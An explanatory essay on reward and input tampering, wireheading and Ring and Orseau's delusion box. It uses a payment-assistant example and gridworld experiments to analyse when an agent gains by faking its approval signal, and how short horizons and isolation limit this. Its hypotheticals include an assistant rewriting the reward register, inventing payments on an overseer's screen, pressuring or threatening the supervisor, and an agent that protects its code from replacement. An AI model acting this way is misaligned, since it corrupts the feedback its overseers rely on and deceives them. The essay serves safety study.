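# Tampering with the input channel when an AI's objective tracks observed approval

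## What separates a person's approval from the signal that reports it?

An AI system meant to please or obey someone receives only a record of that person's approval, such as a key press, a rating out of five, or a number in a computer's memory. Tampering with the input channel means scoring well by controlling that record, or the information it is based on, instead of doing work the person approves of. Researchers mostly discuss this as a risk from more capable systems, but small versions have already appeared in experiments.

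An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in order to score well on an *objective*. It learns about its surroundings through *observations*, such as camera images or text, which usually show only part of the state of the world. Many agents are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent receives a number called the *reward* at each step and the objective is to maximize the sum of these rewards. A *reward function* is the rule or program that computes the reward from information about the world. For a chess program, the rule can be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and a computer can apply it without error. Most tasks that people care about can't be checked this way, so designers have to build a system for judging them, often one that involves a person.

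Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this machinery the reward process in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two numbers that standard accounts of reinforcement learning treat as one. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. The *intended reward* is the number it would receive if the machinery reported what the designers meant.

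### From the work to the number

Suppose Ana supervises a software assistant that pays her firm's suppliers. When the assistant reports that a task is finished, Ana looks at a screen that lists the payments and presses a key if she approves. The key sends a signal down a wire to a small program, which sets a memory cell called the *reward register* to 1. If no signal arrives, the program sets the register to 0. The assistant's objective is the sum of these values over all its tasks.

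Ana is the *principal*, the person the assistant should serve. The *input channel* is the physical chain that carries information from her and from the world to the assistant. The *approval signal* is the trace her approval leaves in that channel. At each link after the first, something other than good work can change what reaches the next link.

| Link | Ordinary operation | Interference |
|---|---|---|
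| State of the accounts | The assistant pays the suppliers | None: changing this is the job |
| What Ana sees | The screen lists payments from the bank's records | The assistant adds payments that the bank never made |
| Ana's judgement | Ana decides whether the work is good | The assistant flatters Ana, wears her down or threatens her |
| The key | Ana presses it if she approves | The assistant gets a robot arm, or a passing colleague, to press it |
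| The wire | A pulse runs from the key to the program | A device clipped to the wire sends a pulse of its own |
| The register | The program writes 1 for a pulse and 0 for none | The assistant rewrites the program, or writes 1 into the register |
| The number optimised | The assistant's software reads the register and adds the value to a running total | The assistant alters the total |

Say the assistant handles ten tasks in a week and does six of them well. If every link works, Ana presses the key six times, and the observed and intended rewards are both 6. If the assistant writes a 1 into the register after every task, the observed reward is 10 while the intended reward is still 6.

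Such gaps can also arise without tampering. Ana may press the key by accident, or overlook a duplicate payment and approve a seventh task that she would have rejected on a closer look. The observed reward is then 7, even though the assistant has not interfered with anything. Even when Ana sincerely approves a task, the accounts may still contain errors.

### Four ways to raise the number without doing the job

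In a simplified version of the models that Everitt and colleagues use, the observed reward is *R*(*O*(*s*)), where *s* is the state of the world, which honest work improves; *O* is the process that turns this state into information; and *R* is the reward function.

*Reward function tampering* changes *R* or the number it outputs. In the office, the assistant edits the program at the end of the wire so that it writes 1 whether or not a pulse arrives. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to replace the reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Their partly real example is a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Anthropic compares reward tampering to a person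 hacking their employer's payroll system to add a zero to their salary.

Changing a reward function is not always tampering, since Ana's firm may have good reasons to revise the program. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as the agent's influence breaking a condition the designers relied on, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. Whether a change counts as tampering therefore depends partly on what the designers assumed, so nobody can tell from the code alone.

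*Input tampering* changes *O*. The reward function, or the human judge, works as before but scores false information. For example, Ana applies her usual standards to the invented payments on her screen and presses the key in good faith. The false pulse on the wire is also input tampering, because the program treats it as it would a real one. In a hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

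A photograph held in front of a camera is a harder case, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues count this as input tampering because it changes the relationship between the image and the task-relevant features of the world. A robot also changes that relationship when it turns its head, so their definition counts a change as tampering only if the agent pushes the relationship outside the range that the designers intended.

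*Gaming* exploits a badly written *R* without altering *O* or *R*. The rule in Ana's office gives one point per approved task, so the assistant splits a single payment run into forty tasks of one invoice each. Ana sees correct information about each task, finds the work properly done and presses the key forty times. The fault is in the rule, since every link reported accurately.

The border between gaming and input tampering is not firm, and Everitt and colleagues at one point describe input tampering as a special variety of gaming. DeepMind (2020), the AI laboratory, describes a case near this border, in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator. DeepMind takes the case from a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues and files it under "specification gaming", a broad label for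 satisfying an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose. By the photograph test it looks more like input tampering, since the position of the hand broke the link between the picture and the grasp. The agent could learn this behavior without any concept of a camera or of deception, because the evaluator's mistakes led to reward.

The remaining route is to influence Ana herself. The assistant might submit its tasks late on a Friday, each with a note that the suppliers' staff will go unpaid if she hesitates. The screen is accurate and the key, wire and register all work, but Ana's judgement has shifted, or she no longer feels free to act on it. Everitt and colleagues mention, as a hypothesis, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions in order to collect more "likes". They classify influence over the feedback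 that trains a reward function as a form of reward function tampering. When the feedback comes from a person, there is a practical reason to treat this influence separately, because an engineer who inspected every piece of equipment in Ana's office would find nothing wrong.

### "Wireheading"

Many writers use the word *wireheading* for several of these failures. The idea goes back to experiments at McGill University in which Olds and Milner (1954) rewarded rats with electrical stimulation of the brain. The noun came later from Larry Niven's science fiction. In a 1969 novella, he used "wirehead" for a person addicted to current from a brain implant.

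James Olds, a psychologist, planned to study a region of the mid-brain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed its target and ended up in a different nerve pathway. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. The experimenter gave the rat a mild electric shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a box, and the rat kept returning to that corner. Olds then withheld food for 24 hours and placed the rat in a T-shaped runway with mash in both arms. The rat could get the stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stopped there every time without going on to the food. The next experiment used a lever that let an animal stimulate its own brain. The first rat to use one pressed it about once every five seconds. After thirty minutes the experimenter turned off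 the current, and the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

Retellings in the AI literature tend to be more dramatic. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in food, water and sleep and led to premature death, and Everitt and colleagues say the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Olds's description of these first animals supports a narrower claim, that a hungry rat will pass up food within its reach for the sake of the current. The experimenters also built the device themselves, and the rat only had to discover that the lever delivered the current. The result is therefore evidence of what an animal does with such a device, but not of whether it would go looking for one.

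The parallel with AI is nevertheless close for agents that receive a reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the rat's bar to the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In both cases an action raises the reward directly. Hibbard calls the analogy precise for reinforcement learning agents but says it cannot be as precise for agents without a reward signal.

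The term "wireheading" has since come to be used much more broadly. Yampolskiy defines it as triggering the reward system directly, but his human examples include counterfeit money and students who bribe their teachers. His machine examples include a system that simulates the press of an "administer reward button" and one that manipulates its human masters. He treats sensory illusions as an "indirect" form. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, use the word for tampering with the reward function's program or output.

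In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong tried to find what the various uses of the term have in common. By his definition, an agent wireheads when it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal as it should. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. His example is an AI whose task is to raise the air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, alters the wire into the counter, threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire, or builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps in air. It probably does not wirehead if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, although that is also unwanted. Armstrong accepts that the definition leaves unclear cases, since the domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, and the pressure really would have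 gone up.

The definition describes well what the cases have in common, but it uses one name for both threats to Ana and edits to the register. A lock on the register would stop the edits but not the threats, so the narrower terms are more useful for deciding what to protect.

### Why approval is an attractive aim

People build objectives on approval, despite all that can go wrong between Ana and the register, mainly because the alternative is very hard. To specify good bookkeeping in full, Ana would have to write rules about late fees, disputed invoices, suppliers in difficulty and many cases she has never thought about, but she can usually recognise good work when she sees it. DeepMind makes the same point about learning a reward function from human feedback, noting that people often find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify it. The advantage is even greater for broader tasks,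 because nobody has to write down human values.

A system that takes its aims from a person may also be easier to correct. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad, human-like competence) that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope and in the effort it requires. Such a system could ask its user questions before and during a task, which is one reason it might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Whether serving a person is the easier aim is still disputed.

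A current proposal for AI that learns mainly from its own experience, associated with the reinforcement learning researcher David Silver, would adjust the reward function using users' reports of how satisfied they are. The proposal is appealing because a small amount of human data could steer a large amount of autonomous learning. Byrnes (2025) quotes it in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and argues that it will not work.

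But "do what Ana approves of" could refer to several links in the chain. It could mean that Ana would approve if she knew all the facts, or that she approves of what is on her screen. A designer who turns the phrase into something a machine can optimise might end up with "the key goes down" or "the register holds 1". In a week when every link works and Ana makes no mistakes, all of these are true of the same tasks, so we cannot tell from that week's records which one the assistant is pursuing. They are true of different tasks only when something interferes with the chain, and the assistant itself may cause that interference.

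Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement learning agent" for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. By definition, such an agent's objective is the signal at the far end of the chain from Ana, whatever its designers intended.

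## Why does an objective defined on a signal favour controlling the signal?

An objective defined on the register's total does not by itself make an agent tamper. Ana's assistant can raise the total by paying suppliers correctly, and there would be no conflict if that were the only way it could affect the total. But it can also affect other links in the chain. Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out which links matter. These are graphs that show what affects what, with the agent's choices and objective marked.

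### How to read a causal influence diagram

A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square *decision nodes* stand for the agent's choices. Diamond-shaped *utility nodes* stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes, which here are the rewards. Round *chance nodes* stand for everything else, such as the state of the accounts. A solid arrow means one node may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it chooses.

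An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps the agent score well. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The first condition requires a chain of arrows from a decision to the event, and the second requires a chain from the event to a reward. So influencing a node X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

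In Ana's office, the longest path runs from the assistant's action to the accounts, through each later link to the register, and then to the reward. Shorter paths go straight from the action to the screen, the wire or the register. All of these nodes are candidates. The weather may affect whether Ana comes in to press the key, but it isn't a candidate because the assistant can't change it. The suppliers' goodwill isn't a candidate either, as long as nothing they feel reaches Ana or the register. Ana may care a great deal about their goodwill, but the assistant has no instrumental goal to protect it.

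Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this rule precise. Suppose the agent could use its decision to set X while everything else stayed as an optimal policy would leave it. X carries an *instrumental control incentive* if this would change the agent's expected score for every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, so the opinions are on a path from the decision to the score.

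Saying that a diagram "allows" an incentive is weaker than saying that the assistant "has" one. An arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and the theorem guarantees only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. For example, the assistant might be able to write to the register, but only by taking longer than it will be running. The diagram would still include that path, but the assistant would gain nothing by using it. Researchers can therefore use a diagram to prove that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present. This is why the two main claims below contain the word "may".

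### When the agent can change the reward function

The first model of Everitt and colleagues starts from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Normally the reward function is fixed. Here it has settings that can change, written Θᴿₜ for the settings at time *t*, and the observed reward is

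*R*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θᴿₜ),

where *S*ₜ is the state of the world. The intended reward comes from the same formula with the settings that the designers meant. The agent's actions can affect both the state and the settings, and so can legitimate updates from the user.

A standard agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of the observed rewards. An action can increase this sum by changing the state, which is how the designers hoped the agent would work, or by changing the reward function's settings, Θᴿ, so that the same state yields more reward. The sum counts reward gained either way equally, and the intended settings are not part of it. This leads to the paper's Claim 1, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function.

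Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a *gridworld*, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The board has a goal area, and rocks and diamonds that the agent can push. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in the goal area, so in the basic version the reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

In the version with a changeable reward function, two numbers on the board set the values of a diamond and a rock. Each number is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on its square. At the start, rocks are mistakenly worth +1 and diamonds −1. Visiting a square marked "user" corrects the mistake by setting diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the squares that hold the two numbers.

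The agent that maximizes observed reward breaks these assumptions. It sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, while the intended reward is 0. It gains nothing from the user's correction, which would make every rock reduce its observed reward.

This optimal plan was worked out from the rules, but agents have also learned to tamper in practice. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a variant in which the reward depends on words lying on the board, and the agent can push the words to change what counts. The board has more rocks than diamonds, so the most rewarding plan is to push the reward word first and then collect rocks. A standard agent quickly learned that tampering increased its reward. It collected more reward than a redesigned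 agent that left the words alone, but far fewer diamonds.

The agent in the gridworld steps on a square because the sum of its later rewards is larger if it does. This derivation doesn't assume malice or a wish to deceive. The agent has no view about the user and does not need a concept of cheating. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, says that deception, manipulation and resistance to shutdown can also arise without malice, when a system optimises a poorly specified goal in an open-ended environment.

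### When the agent can change the input

Locking the reward function would not be enough, because it still has to get its information from somewhere. In the second model, neither the agent nor the reward function sees the full state of the world. Both work from an observation,

*O*ₜ = *O*(*S*ₜ; Θᴼₜ),

where Θᴼₜ describes how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task. For a camera, this would include whether someone has taped a picture over the lens. The reward is computed from the observations, and the agent's actions can change Θᴼ. A path therefore runs from the action to Θᴼ, then to the observation, then to the reward. Claim 6 of the paper is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. The delusion box, which replaces an agent's observations wholesale, is an extreme case.

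The matching gridworld has rocks and diamonds again, but the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special squares let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to what it sees. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures taped to part of the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. Adding a fifth fake removes all of them.

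Here the reward-maximizing agent visits the fake-diamond square until all four visible squares show a diamond. Then it walks to the goal area and collects the reward for a view full of diamonds, without having pushed any real ones.

Tampering with the reward function is easier for an engineer to check for than tampering with its input. A reward function is usually a program, so an engineer can run it on any input and see the output. The "function" from the world to the camera image takes a whole state of the world as its input, and nobody can test it on states that have not occurred.

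### How likely must tampering be to succeed?

*Agent Incentives* warns that its results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. For that we need numbers.

Suppose Ana's assistant has 100 tasks left and would win her approval on 80% of them by honest work, for an expected total of 80. Gaining control of the register would take as long as 5 tasks. If the attempt succeeds, the assistant records a 1 for each of the remaining 95 tasks. If it fails, Ana's firm shuts the assistant down and it earns nothing. With a probability of success *p*, tampering earns 95*p* on average, which is more than 80 when *p* exceeds 80/95, or about 0.84.

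In general, with *n* tasks left, an honest approval rate *q* and *k* tasks lost to the attempt, tampering pays when

*p* > *nq* / (*n* − *k*).

| Tasks left | Honest approval rate | Honest work earns | Successful tampering earns | Tampering pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 95 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 995 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 95 | 0.32 |
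| 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

Having more tasks ahead strengthens the incentive to tamper, but only up to a point. As the number of tasks grows, the 5 lost tasks become a smaller share of the total, and the chance of success needed to justify tampering falls towards the honest approval rate. With fewer than about 25 tasks, too few remain to make up for the lost 5, so even an attempt that was certain to succeed would earn less approval than honest work.

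The approval rate matters much more. An assistant that is bad at its job, or has a very hard one, has less to lose by tampering. If Ana becomes stricter and the honest rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.74. Her closer checking improves the signal, but it also makes tampering more attractive unless it makes tampering harder.

The result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the firm undoes the damage and lets the assistant go back to work, the assistant loses only the 5 tasks it spent on the attempt. A failed attempt is then worth 76, which is 80% of the remaining 95, and tampering has the higher expected value once its chance of success exceeds about 0.21.

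Finally, the example assumes the register can hold nothing larger than 1. Nayebi considers an agent that can permanently replace all later rewards with a constant more than twice the most it could otherwise earn in a step. If Ana's assistant could write a 2 into the register after each task, successful tampering would be worth 190, and the original threshold of 0.84 would drop to 0.42. Capping the number therefore reduces the incentive to tamper but doesn't eliminate it.

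A more capable assistant would probably be better at both honest work and tampering, so we can't tell from these sums whether the incentive to tamper grows with capability. But the honest rate may level off well below 1 if the tasks are hard or Ana is difficult to please, while the assistant's skill with computers need not have a similar limit.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a general result for the case where tampering carries no penalty and always works. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1. The agent multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

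An agent that always tampers earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total. An agent that takes one honest step and then does as well as possible earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, whatever the discount factor. If Ana's assistant could tamper freely and without risk, each honest task would earn it 0.2 less on average than tampering.

The proof's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, which stipulate that tampering is the best action at every step. The proof is useful because it shows that honest work can win only if one of those assumptions is false. Either the agent can't influence the measurement, or its influence doesn't last, or the manipulated reward is no better than the honest one after accounting for what the agent loses and risks by tampering.

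### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

These calculations identify the best plan, but a real agent may never find it. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them. They leave open whether making use of them requires advanced causal reasoning. An agent that learns by trial and error might tamper by accident and do it again because it was rewarded, without understanding the channel.

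Agents can also go wrong when the incentive is very small. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a gridworld. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents earned extra reward for relieving three artificial "needs" that built up over time. They could relieve these needs by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. Some agents also had a tampering action that reset all the needs to zero.

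The reward for relieving needs was capped at 0.75 per episode, however often an agent tampered. Metoyer checked 200 board layouts and found that on every one an agent could earn more than that by solving the task. The best plans that included tampering used it once or twice and still went on to the goal. In a simplified version of the task, access to the tampering action raised the best possible total reward by less than 0.05.

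Agents with the tampering action learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. An analysis of incentives alone would have predicted only a little harmless tampering. The agents' choices stayed close to random, so the failures came more from an easy reward interfering with learning than from skilled tampering. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action, the agents solved the task in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, they solved it in only 3 of 20 runs.

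The experiment used small agents and a reward that designers seldom use on its own, so we should not assume that other systems would fail at the same rate. But it does show that designers need to know what the learning process will do on the way to the optimum, even when the optimum is safe.

### When is the incentive weak or absent?

An agent gains nothing by tampering if honest work already earns the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues note, as an exception to Claim 1, that an agent whose reward function gives the highest reward in every state has no instrumental goal to change it. A high approval rate for honest work can also remove the incentive to tamper. With 100 tasks left, 5 of which would be lost to the attempt, Ana's assistant gains nothing by tampering if she approves at least 95% of its honest work. Such rates are plausible for easy tasks, but less so for the difficult ones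 that people most want help with.

The incentive is also absent if the agent can't reach the channel. Suppose the register sits on a separate computer that the assistant can affect only through Ana's key. Then there is no direct path from its actions to the register, so it has no instrumental goal to write to the register directly. But this proof holds only if the diagram is accurate. Omitting an arrow assumes that the equipment provides no direct path, and a forgotten maintenance connection would make that assumption false. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

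The firm also cannot isolate Ana, because she has to see some of the assistant's work to judge it. The assistant's behaviour can therefore still affect its reward through her judgement. Ward, Everitt and colleagues study this problem in systems trained on human feedback. They point out that the incentive to influence the judge exists even in a single exchange, though its effect is stronger over longer ones.

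A short horizon removes the incentive for tampering that sacrifices reward now to gain more later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an agent to maximize only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be in future. They prove that this agent has an incentive to control only current states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all later ones. They tested this in a gridworld where an agent could block a camera with one box and then score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but an agent with a one-step horizon did not. In a later reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the rate of tampering was 91.5% under ordinary training and zero under the short-horizon method.

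A short horizon does not help against tampering that takes a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If Ana's assistant could write to the register in the course of an ordinary task, it would lose no tasks to the attempt, so *k* would be 0. The threshold would then equal the honest approval rate, whether the assistant had a thousand tasks ahead of it or one. A short-sighted agent also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, because the overseer's opinion is part of its immediate reward.

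The remaining brake on input tampering is the agent's own need for information. When an agent and its reward function share the same observations, falsifying them deprives the agent of information too, which can reduce its later reward. This may be too weak to prevent tampering. In the gridworld with the taped pictures, the fake diamonds cover everything the agent can see, but it can still walk to the goal area, so tampering remains its best plan. The brake disappears when the agent and its reward function use different observations. For example, Ana judges the work from her screen, while the assistant reads the bank's records directly, so it can fill her screen with invented payments and still use the records to identify which suppliers it has not paid.

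## What is the delusion box, and which agents use it?

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and asked which kinds of agents would use it. They argued that agents seeking reward, a fixed goal, or correct predictions would all use the box, and that only an agent seeking knowledge would have no lasting use for it.

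### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment into two parts. The *inner environment* is the world in the ordinary sense, such as Ana's office and the bank. The delusion box sits between this world and the agent. It takes each observation *oᵉ* from the inner environment and applies a function *d* to it, so the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*oᵉ*).

The agent chooses *d*. Each of its actions combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box to run. At the start, *d* passes every observation through unchanged. Ana's assistant could leave it that way, or it could send a program that turns every 0 from the register into a 1 or replaces the bank's records with a list of settled invoices.

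The box stands for any mechanism with this effect. Ring and Orseau think a real agent would probably find one, because it would have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs. Their box is easier to use than most real mechanisms, though, because the agent gives up nothing to use it, it never fails, and nothing in the inner environment can read its program.

The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. It has to learn from experience that there is a box, and *P*(DB) is the probability it assigns to the box existing.

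### Four agents with one design

All four agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program that could have produced its past observations as a possible environment. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI then maximizes its expected total reward across these environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to study the limits of what an agent could do.

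Ring and Orseau keep this design and change what the agent maximizes. A *utility function* *u* scores the history *h* of actions and observations, and a weight *w* sets how much each step counts. The value of a history is

*v*(*h*) = *w* · *u*(*h*) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) *v*(*hao*).

The first term is the score at the current step. The second is the value of the best next action *a*, averaged over the observations *o* that might follow it, weighted by ρ, the agent's probability for each observation.

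| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward *r*, between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of the observation | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicted the observation, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally |
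| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total starting weight of the environments that fit the history | Only the step *m* steps ahead |

Every one of these scores depends on the agent's own history. None of them refers directly to the inner environment.

### The reward-seeking agent

According to Statement 1 of the paper, the reward-seeking agent will use the box. It can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. The only open question is how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it will use it.

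Suppose honest work earns an average reward of *r̄* per step in a world with a box. Ring and Orseau assume, generously, that honest work would earn the maximum of 1 in a world without one. Writing *P* for *P*(DB), the expected value of honest work is then less than

*P* · *r̄* + (1 − *P*) · 1 = 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*).

Using the box earns 1 if it exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is at least *P*. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* is larger than 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*). Rearranged, this is

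*P*(DB) > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

If honest work earns an average reward *r̄* of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is 91%. It is below 100% whenever *r̄* is below 1, so even a very successful honest agent would switch if it became sure enough.

These figures are upper limits, because the assumptions favour honest work. If honest work earned *r̄* with or without a box, and a failed attempt earned nothing, the agent would switch as soon as *P* exceeded *r̄*. If *r̄* were 0.5, it would need to be only 50% sure. Ana's assistant faced the same threshold when it had many tasks left and a failed attempt meant shutdown.

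Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made a similar argument some years earlier. According to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The entry cites a message in the SL4 mailing list archive, whose folder number, 0501, suggests it was sent in January 2005. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a version of the argument in which AIXI's programmers press a button when it does something they like, and AIXI uses its intelligence to take control of the button.

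Ring and Orseau's main addition was to show that similar reasoning applies to agents that receive no reward at all.

### Goals and predictions can be faked too

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to falsify, but its goal is still a condition on what it observes. Suppose Ana's assistant reaches its goal once it sees an invoice, a bank payment and a supplier's receipt, in that order. Ring and Orseau write *o*⁺ for the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, so here its length |*o*⁺| is 3. Getting the real documents takes longer, say *l* = 10 steps, because the bank and the supplier need time to respond.

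Each step of delay halves the value of success. Honest work is therefore worth 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, while showing itself the three documents through the box is worth 2⁻³, or 0.125. The agent will use the box if *P*(DB) · 2⁻³ exceeds 2⁻¹⁰. In general, the condition is

*P*(DB) > 2^(|*o*⁺| − *l*),

which comes to 2⁻⁷ here, or about 0.008. The assistant would try the box even if it thought there was a 99% chance that no box existed.

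The threshold is so low mainly because this agent heavily discounts the future. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of by half, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 0.93. The box also has no advantage if honest work can produce the right observations just as quickly.

The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to make its observations easy to predict. If the box showed a blank screen at every step, the agent would never make another error. Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 3 that the agent will use the box, and their argument depends on how fast it learns that the box exists. They reason that each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. If the true environment has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent needs about 100 errors to learn to predict it. The environments that contain a box have a larger combined weight, perhaps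 2⁻¹⁰, so about 10 errors should be enough to learn that there is a box.

This argument is looser than the first two. Environments with a box can differ in every other way, so an error may rule out many of them along with environments that have no box. A bound on the number of errors for one environment therefore doesn't directly apply to a whole group. But the conclusion is plausible for an agent that has already found the box, since a complicated world will keep surprising the agent, unlike a blank screen.

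### Why the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box

The knowledge-seeking agent scores well by ruling out possible environments. For example, it might start with eight, each with a weight of 1/8, four of which contain a box. Discovering the box rules out the other four, leaving a total weight of 1/2 and a score of −0.5. If the agent then programs the box to show a fixed list of payments, it would expect that list in all four remaining environments, so seeing the list rules out none of them. Looking at the real accounts might rule out three, which would reduce the total weight to 1/8 and raise the score to −0.125.

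In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau gave an intuition for why the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. An agent can easily give itself a reward, but it can't gain new knowledge by planting information in the environment, because it already knows what it planted. Orseau suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial objective with this protection, but wasn't sure.

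Statement 4 is more limited than the other three. It concerns an ideal version of the agent that already knows how the environment will respond to its actions, and it rules out only *consistent* use of the box. Ring and Orseau expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn how the environment responds. Either version could still use the box occasionally, for example if that helped to reveal how the box worked.

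Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent's 2011 design works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In other environments, the agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Every random pattern on the screen rules out the programs that predicted a different one, so the agent's score keeps improving although it learns nothing useful. Orseau accepted that one could call this self-delusion. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) proposed a new version and showed that it does not treat noise as information.

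### Which agents go blind

The reward-seeking agent can use the box and still see the world, because its observation consists of a reward and other information, and the box can change the reward without changing the rest. Ana's assistant could set every reward to 1 and go on reading the bank's real records. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

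The other two agents that use the box have to give up more. The goal-seeking agent must replace real observations with ones that satisfy its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent must replace them with ones it can predict. Ring and Orseau describe both as blinding themselves.

The need for accurate information therefore gives the reward-seeking agent only a weak reason to avoid the delusion box, because the agent can falsify its reward and still watch for danger. People may refuse hard drugs because they expect long-term harm, but that reason applies less to this agent, even if it is far-sighted.

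### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first half of the paper, the agents cannot die, so they risk nothing by using the box. In the second half, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An action now has a third part, in which the agent proposes its own code for the next step. The environment then returns the code that will actually run.

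They also define a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

As long as its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent can keep the box set to 1, so its reward is 1. If something replaces the code, the reward drops to 0. The two agents therefore receive the same score at every step, and the same actions are best for both.

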